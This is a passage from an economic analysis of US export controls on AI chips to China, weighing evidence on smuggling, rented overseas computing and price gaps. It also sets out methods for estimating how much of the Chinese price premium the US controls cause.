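Contracts and shipping records can confirm individual cases without a model. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, published a study of such records in September. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

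These figures are much smaller than Epoch AI's. The servers in the Supermicro case alone are worth almost 190 times as much as the 50 shipments. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention by name, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. In an earlier search, in 2024, it went through more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers. Such searches show that restricted chips reach China and who some of the buyers are, but they can't give a total, partly because private companies don't have to publish their purchases as public institutions often do.

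The contracts also provide little information about prices. The 56 chips cost about $30,000 each on average, but C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) shows that the hardware in these documents ranges from A100s to gaming cards. Many of the chips were also part of large orders for other equipment.

Seizures provide another kind of evidence. On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers stopped 30 AI servers at the country's main airport, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The paperwork listed them as electric components. Officers linked the shipment to a group behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June involving 72 servers. They said only that the October servers were going to another Asian country.

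The officers valued the shipment at about $407,000 per server, while Chinese resellers were asking about $2.5 million for a B300 server that month. Fortune doesn't name the chip model, so the two prices may not be comparable. But we would expect a valuation that low if most of the markup arises after a server reaches China.

### Rented computing

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models in data centres there, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). They planned to bring the finished models home. Customs officers would have recorded the servers as imports into Malaysia, with no import into China.

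Payments for rented computing belong in statistics on trade in services, which group them with payments for software and other computer services. No customs code covers these rentals, and Epoch AI's estimate leaves them out. They were generally legal when the estimate appeared, but the November 2026 rule now restricts them.

Nobody has published a reliable total for the chips and computing that trade records do not show. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for those who can't import chips. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that the US government was still working out how Chinese AI companies rented the chips.

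### How the gaps bias each estimate

Suppose China would have imported chips worth 100 without the controls. With them, customs officers record only 20, but another 40 arrive unrecorded. All three values use the price before the controls, and the elasticity is 5.

| What the analyst counts | Total | Calculation | Equivalent tax |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Recorded imports | 20 | (100 ÷ 20)^(1/5) − 1 | 38% |
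| Recorded and unrecorded imports | 60 | (100 ÷ 60)^(1/5) − 1 | 11% |
| All imports, plus 20 of rented computing | 80 | (100 ÷ 80)^(1/5) − 1 | 4.6% |

The 38% describes the barrier to legal imports, and the 11% describes the barrier to getting chips by any route. The markup on a smuggled chip could be much higher than either.

The analyst has to value the unrecorded chips at the old price. If chips worth 40 at that price sell for five times as much, buyers pay 200 for them. Adding 200 to the recorded 20 would make imports appear to have more than doubled, which is equivalent to a 15% subsidy.

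Uncertainty about smuggling also makes the equivalent tax uncertain. Epoch AI's range for smuggling runs from 0.44 to 2.4 times its median. If the 40 unrecorded chips were equally uncertain, the true number would be between about 18 and 97. The equivalent tax would be 22% at the low end of that range and −3% at the high end.

Chips that reach China through another country can distort a gravity model twice, because they are missing from China's recorded imports and added to the other country's. Suppose the unrecorded 40 went through Malaysia, and the comparison countries, including Malaysia, would otherwise have imported 400. Their recorded imports rise by 10%, which makes China's fall look larger by comparison and raises the equivalent tax from 38% to 41%.

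The next table gives the direction of each bias when an analyst uses the result as an estimate of the denial wedge.

| What the records miss | Gravity estimate | Unit-value estimate | Resale price gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips made in Taiwan | Too low if based on US exports | Too low if based on US exports | No effect |
| Chips inside servers | Usually too low | Either direction | No effect if both prices are for the same server |
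| Smuggled chips | Too high | Too low | No effect, because resellers' quotes cover these chips |
| Computing rented abroad | Too high | Too high | Too high |

Servers usually make a gravity estimate too low because a ban on them doesn't reduce trade recorded under the codes for bare chips. They can make it too high if suppliers start shipping finished servers in place of bare chips, since recorded chip imports then fall although buyers get the same computing. Estimates based on unit values can be wrong in either direction because one recorded item might be a single graphics card or a server with eight chips.

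Smuggling makes gravity estimates too high, because it hides part of the remaining trade and so exaggerates the fall in quantity. It makes unit-value estimates too low, because the chips with the highest markups are left out of the average price. Rented computing makes all three estimates too high, because a company that can rent chips in Malaysia at a normal rate doesn't have to pay a reseller in Shenzhen.

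These biases can't simply be added together, because smuggling can inflate a gravity estimate only if the data would have covered the same goods had they been traded legally. The product codes Bonnet and colleagues use don't include servers, so adding every smuggled server to China's imports would leave their 21.6% estimate unchanged. But a study of servers that used exporters' records would count the $3.2 billion missing from Malaysia's figures as trade that the controls had stopped.

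## Separating the US controls from other causes of the gap

Even complete records of prices and shipments wouldn't show how much of the gap the US controls caused. A price gap reflects every difference between the Chinese and American markets, and a trade shortfall reflects everything that reduced imports. In early 2026, for example, the Chinese government was delaying the same chips that the US government had just agreed to release.

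### Other reasons for high prices and missing imports

Chinese import restrictions are the hardest cause to tell apart from US controls, because they also make foreign chips scarcer in China. By contrast, official pressure to buy Chinese chips reduces demand for Nvidia's products, which lowers both imports and resale prices. An estimate based on import volumes would therefore overstate the effect of the US controls, and one based on resale prices would understate it.

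A single decision can also have both causes. Fang, citing Reuters, reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, and attributes this to a shortage of Nvidia chips. If the US controls caused that shortage, they also caused the lost imports. But a company that expected Beijing to block its next Nvidia order would also move its budget to Chinese chips.

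A worldwide shortage shouldn't change the price gap if both prices follow the market. According to figures from the data company Silicon Data in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* (2026), the spot rent of a B200 rose by 28% between May and November 2026, while the rent on a two-year contract rose by only 14%. If Chinese resale prices followed the rental market and the US list price of a server didn't, the gap would have widened without any change in the controls.

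Stockpiling before a rule takes effect makes a before-and-after comparison overstate the lasting fall in imports and understate the rise in prices. Suppose China normally imports 100 chips a month, and buyers who expect a new rule bring forward 30 of next month's chips. Imports are 130 in the month before the rule and 70 in the month after, a fall of 46% even if the rule has no lasting effect. The rush also raises prices before the rule, and the stockpiles hold them down afterwards.

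Rising demand for AI can widen the gap even if enforcement of the controls doesn't change. Suppose the controls make a chip 50% more expensive in China in January, and by June the gap is 200% because Chinese demand has grown while the number of smuggled chips hasn't. If Nvidia could have shipped as many chips as buyers wanted, there would have been no gap in either month without the controls. In that case the controls account for the whole 200% in June, even though none of the increase since January came from tighter enforcement.

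### Two barriers on the same chip

Suppose a chip would cost 100 in China with no restrictions, 140 with either US controls or Chinese import restrictions alone, and 150 with both. The US controls then add 40 to the price if China has no import restrictions, but only 10 if it does.

If the Chinese restrictions stay, lifting the US controls lowers the price from 150 to 140, so the controls add 7% to the price. If China has already lifted its restrictions, the US controls add 40%. Both figures are correct, but a US official would use the 7% to estimate the effect of lifting the controls now, or the 40% if they expect China to open its market.

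The denial wedge compares the present with a world without the US controls, so its size depends on whether China would restrict imports in that world. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* (2026) says Beijing wants to depend less on Western chips, but leaves open whether it blocked the H200 only to gain something in negotiations with Washington. The wedge is the full 50% if Beijing was bargaining over the US controls, since its restrictions wouldn't exist without them, and 7% if it would have protected Chinese chipmakers anyway. Price data can't show which is true, so an analyst has to state which case the estimate assumes.

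### The H200 and its 25% duty

The US barrier seems easy to measure for the H200, because from January 2026 it had a stated rate. The White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) put a 25% duty on certain advanced chips entering the United States from 15 January. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and some other domestic uses are exempt. The duty targets foreign-made chips that pass through the country on their way to customers abroad, as ARY News' *Trump strikes 25% tariff on Nvidia's H200 AI chips bound for China* (2026) explains. Importers who re-export goods can often reclaim the duty, but the proclamation rules that out.

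A chip made in Taiwan would have no reason to pass through the United States if BIS didn't require it. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, while shipments to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. A laboratory in the United States must also test a sample of the chips before they leave. Together, these rules make a US import duty work much like a tax on exports to China.

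The 25% duty is only part of the US barrier, so it isn't the tariff equivalent of the whole. BIS also imposes two conditions that work like a quota: shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and the exporter has to certify that its Chinese sales won't delay any American order. The duty may also raise the Chinese price by less than 25%, since Nvidia could absorb some of it by charging less.

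At first, Chinese buyers couldn't get H200s legally at any price. In January the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese customs officers were holding H200s at the border, according to Tom's Hardware, and the Chinese government had told technology companies to pause their purchases. *Nvidia Chips Fetch Record Premiums On China's Black Market* (Lahiri, 2026), citing the same newspaper, reports that resellers were asking about 2.3 million yuan ($330,000) for a server with eight H200s. This was roughly 50% above the official Chinese price of about 1.5 million yuan. On 24 February David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a congressional committee that Nvidia hadn't yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). This seems to conflict with the reports of H200s at the border,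 but perhaps Nvidia didn't count undelivered chips as sales, or the chips belonged to other sellers.

The duty can't explain the resale premium. Even if Nvidia had added the full duty to the official price, a legal H200 would have cost 25% more, and no one would have paid a reseller 50% more. Something other than price was keeping buyers from ordering legally.

The Chinese restrictions may also have contributed to the gap. They blocked legal imports and probably made smuggling more expensive, since smugglers had to get past Chinese customs as well.

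A shortage is another. Lahiri reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 available. The shadow-price formula for a shortage of computing gives

rise in price = (2 ÷ 0.7)^(1/d) − 1

With a demand elasticity d of 2.6, the price rises by 50%, so the shortage alone could explain the premium. This is only a rough check, because companies may order more than they need when they expect to receive only part of their order, and Nvidia had asked TSMC to make more chips. The shortage also isn't fully separate from US policy, because the requirement not to delay American orders puts Chinese customers at the back of the queue.

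The premium may also be too high. Lahiri gives a price of $27,000 for one H200, so eight cost $216,000, which is almost exactly 1.5 million yuan at the article's exchange rate. The official price therefore seems to cover only the chips, while the resellers were offering complete servers. If the server's other parts cost $50,000, the premium would be 24%.

The next table shows what the US measures could have added to a buyer's cost if the 50% figure is correct. The right-hand column applies if the official price already included the duty. The 88% increase comes from 1.25 × 1.5 = 1.875.

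| Cause of the resale premium | Nvidia absorbed the duty | Buyers paid the duty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only Chinese restrictions and the shortage | 0% | 25% |
| Only the US controls | 50% | 88% |

The US denial wedge could therefore be anywhere from none to all of the premium. The Chinese restrictions were clearly in force, so the bottom row is hard to believe in full. But slow US licensing could have blocked the same orders, and the reports don't show how many licences BIS had approved by then.

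Legal sales began later in the year. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to 25 October would be about 89,000 chips if they were all H200s at $27,000 each, or 4% of what Chinese companies had reportedly ordered for the year. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the shipments then stopped and Nvidia left such sales out of its next forecast. The written US rule stayed the same while sales rose from zero to $2.4 billion a quarter and fell back to zero, so an analyst who looked only at the latest shipments would wrongly conclude that the United States had imposed a complete ban.

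Nvidia hasn't explained the halt. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes its new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". He could be referring to the US or the Chinese government. The 50% premium dates from before legal sales began, so it isn't a reliable guide to the market in December.

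### The November 2026 rule as an event study

An event study compares prices shortly before and after a dated event, on the assumption that little else changed in between. One such event is BIS's announcement of the remote access rule on 16 November 2026. The rule covers data centres in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand if they rent out a large amount of computing to Chinese companies, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Stan (2026) in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*.

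Fang, drawing on the South China Morning Post, compares the near-10% rise in Chinese B300 rents since mid-November with the fall in US rents from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. Chinese rents therefore rose by about 18% relative to US ones:

1.10 ÷ (7.19 ÷ 7.72) − 1 = 18%

This comparison uses US rents as a control, to estimate what would have happened to Chinese rents without the rule. That works only if the rule didn't affect US rents, but Asian data centres soon offered American customers the capacity they had meant for Chinese ones. If that extra supply lowered US rents, the 18% measures how much the rule widened the gap between the two countries' rents, and Chinese tenants' costs rose by less than that.

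The hourly rents come from an index by Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing capacity. Stan says that the company tracks more than 200 data-centre companies, but does not say that the index covers only the United States. If it includes data centres in Asia, the supposed control group contains some of the businesses that the rule restricts.

New supply could also have lowered US rents. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and the related GB300 fell by 10% in November, which the Taiwanese financial site cnyes attributes partly to new supply. If the same supply would have lowered Chinese rents, the 18% is about right. But Stan reports that the B300 rented for only $4.55 a year earlier and that rents rose steadily until October, by about 5% a month. If Chinese rents had been on a similar path, they would have risen a little after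 mid-November anyway.

In the week to 28 November, the B200's implied rent rose by 4.7% to $9.52 an hour in the index that EconoTimes follows, while the B300's fell by 5.7%. The estimated effect of the rule depends on which of these changes the analyst treats as the background trend.

| What Chinese B300 rents would have done without the rule | Effect of the rule on Chinese rents |
|---|---:|
| Fallen by 7%, like Liquid Compute's B300 index | 18% |
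| Stayed the same | 10% |
| Risen for half a month at the earlier rate of about 5% a month | 7% |
| Risen by 4.7%, like the B200 | 5% |

The two comparisons also start on slightly different dates, the Chinese one in mid-November and the US one at the end of October, and Nvidia acted between the two. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 7 November that Nvidia had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Some Chinese tenants may have started looking for computing in China then, which would have raised rents before the event study begins. Nvidia also reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries (Stan). The measured change reflects all of this, as well as how much of the rule companies had expected.

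It may also be only the beginning. Some Chinese tenants could still use their overseas chips in late November because existing data centres have until mid-February to obtain licences.

A rise in Chinese rents also understates the increase for the companies that the rule affects most, which are those that rented chips abroad and now have to rent them in China. Suppose a company was renting chips in Malaysia for $7.72 an hour, and the Chinese rent then rose 10%, from $9.00 to $9.90. A company that always rented in China pays 10% more, but the company that has to move from Malaysia pays 28% more. The two Chinese rents are invented because the actual level isn't public.

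The rule could raise or lower server prices. Chinese companies that can no longer rent abroad may want servers at home, which would raise the Chinese price. But Stan, citing CNBC's reporting, describes thousands of B300s that sellers put up for resale after the rule. This extra supply should lower prices outside China, and it could eventually lower the Chinese price too if smugglers buy some of it.

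Black-market quotes for a B300 server were 7% to 21% higher in the Washington Post's report of 25 November than in Downing's report of 9 November. Different journalists collected the quotes from different sellers, so even a 21% difference could be ordinary variation.

### What a better test would need

A better design would apply the triple difference from the gravity studies to prices, comparing the controlled chip with another product and China with another country. Including the other product removes the effect of anything that made all computer hardware more expensive in China, such as a weaker yuan.

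The comparison product shouldn't be a close substitute for the B300. When buyers can't get a B300, they turn to older Nvidia chips, so the rule raises the price of those chips too, and comparing the B300 with them would hide part of the rule's effect. Ordinary servers avoid this problem, but demand for them depends less on AI, so their prices are a poorer guide to what the B300 would have cost without the rule.

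Choosing a comparison country is harder for rents than for hardware, because a data centre can sell computing anywhere with a good internet connection. According to Stan, Asian data centres are looking for tenants in Western Europe and the United States. An analyst may have to estimate this spillover and remove it from the change in US rents. If displaced capacity added 2% to the supply available to American tenants and their demand elasticity was 0.5, it would have lowered US rents by about 4%. Only about 3 percentage points of the fall in US rents would then be a background trend, and the estimated effect on Chinese rents would be about 14% instead of 18%.

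The prices should come from completed sales or rentals, and each should be recorded with the date, tax, delivery time, exact configuration and, for rentals, contract length. They should also span several rule changes, including some that loosened the controls. The H20 is a good test case because it was banned in April 2025 and the ban was reversed three months later. If the US controls were the main cause of a premium on the chip, the premium should have risen in April and fallen after July.

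Using timing to separate the effects of US and Chinese policy requires dates on which only one government changed its policy. January 2026 is a poor choice, because the US eased its controls within about a week of reports that Chinese customs was holding H200s. Records of individual orders would be better. If BIS licensed an order and Chinese customs then refused it, the Chinese restriction stopped it. BIS expected its January policy to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year, which is a small sample, but each application would have a date, a product and a decision.

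### Reporting a range instead

Without such data, an analyst can report the lowest and highest effects that the evidence allows, and the assumption behind each. For the H200 in January, that range is 0% to 88%. The evidence does not make the midpoint, 44%, more likely than 20% or 70%.

Several causes of a price gap multiply, so the analyst has to divide them out:

1 + US part = (1 + whole gap) ÷ (1 + part from other causes)

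The price gap for a B300 server was 400% in November. If Chinese restrictions and the shortage alone would have made the server 50% more expensive in China, the US controls account for 5 ÷ 1.5 − 1, or 233%. Subtracting 50 from 400 would give 350%, which is far too high.

If other causes added between nothing and 50% to the B300's price in China, the US controls account for a gap of between 233% and 400%. The 50% is the H200 premium in January, assuming that the US controls caused none of it. The range also assumes that the resale quotes and the US list price are correct, and that Beijing wouldn't restrict the B300 more tightly than it restricted the H200. If Beijing would have banned the B300 outright, lifting the US controls might have lowered its price in China very little.
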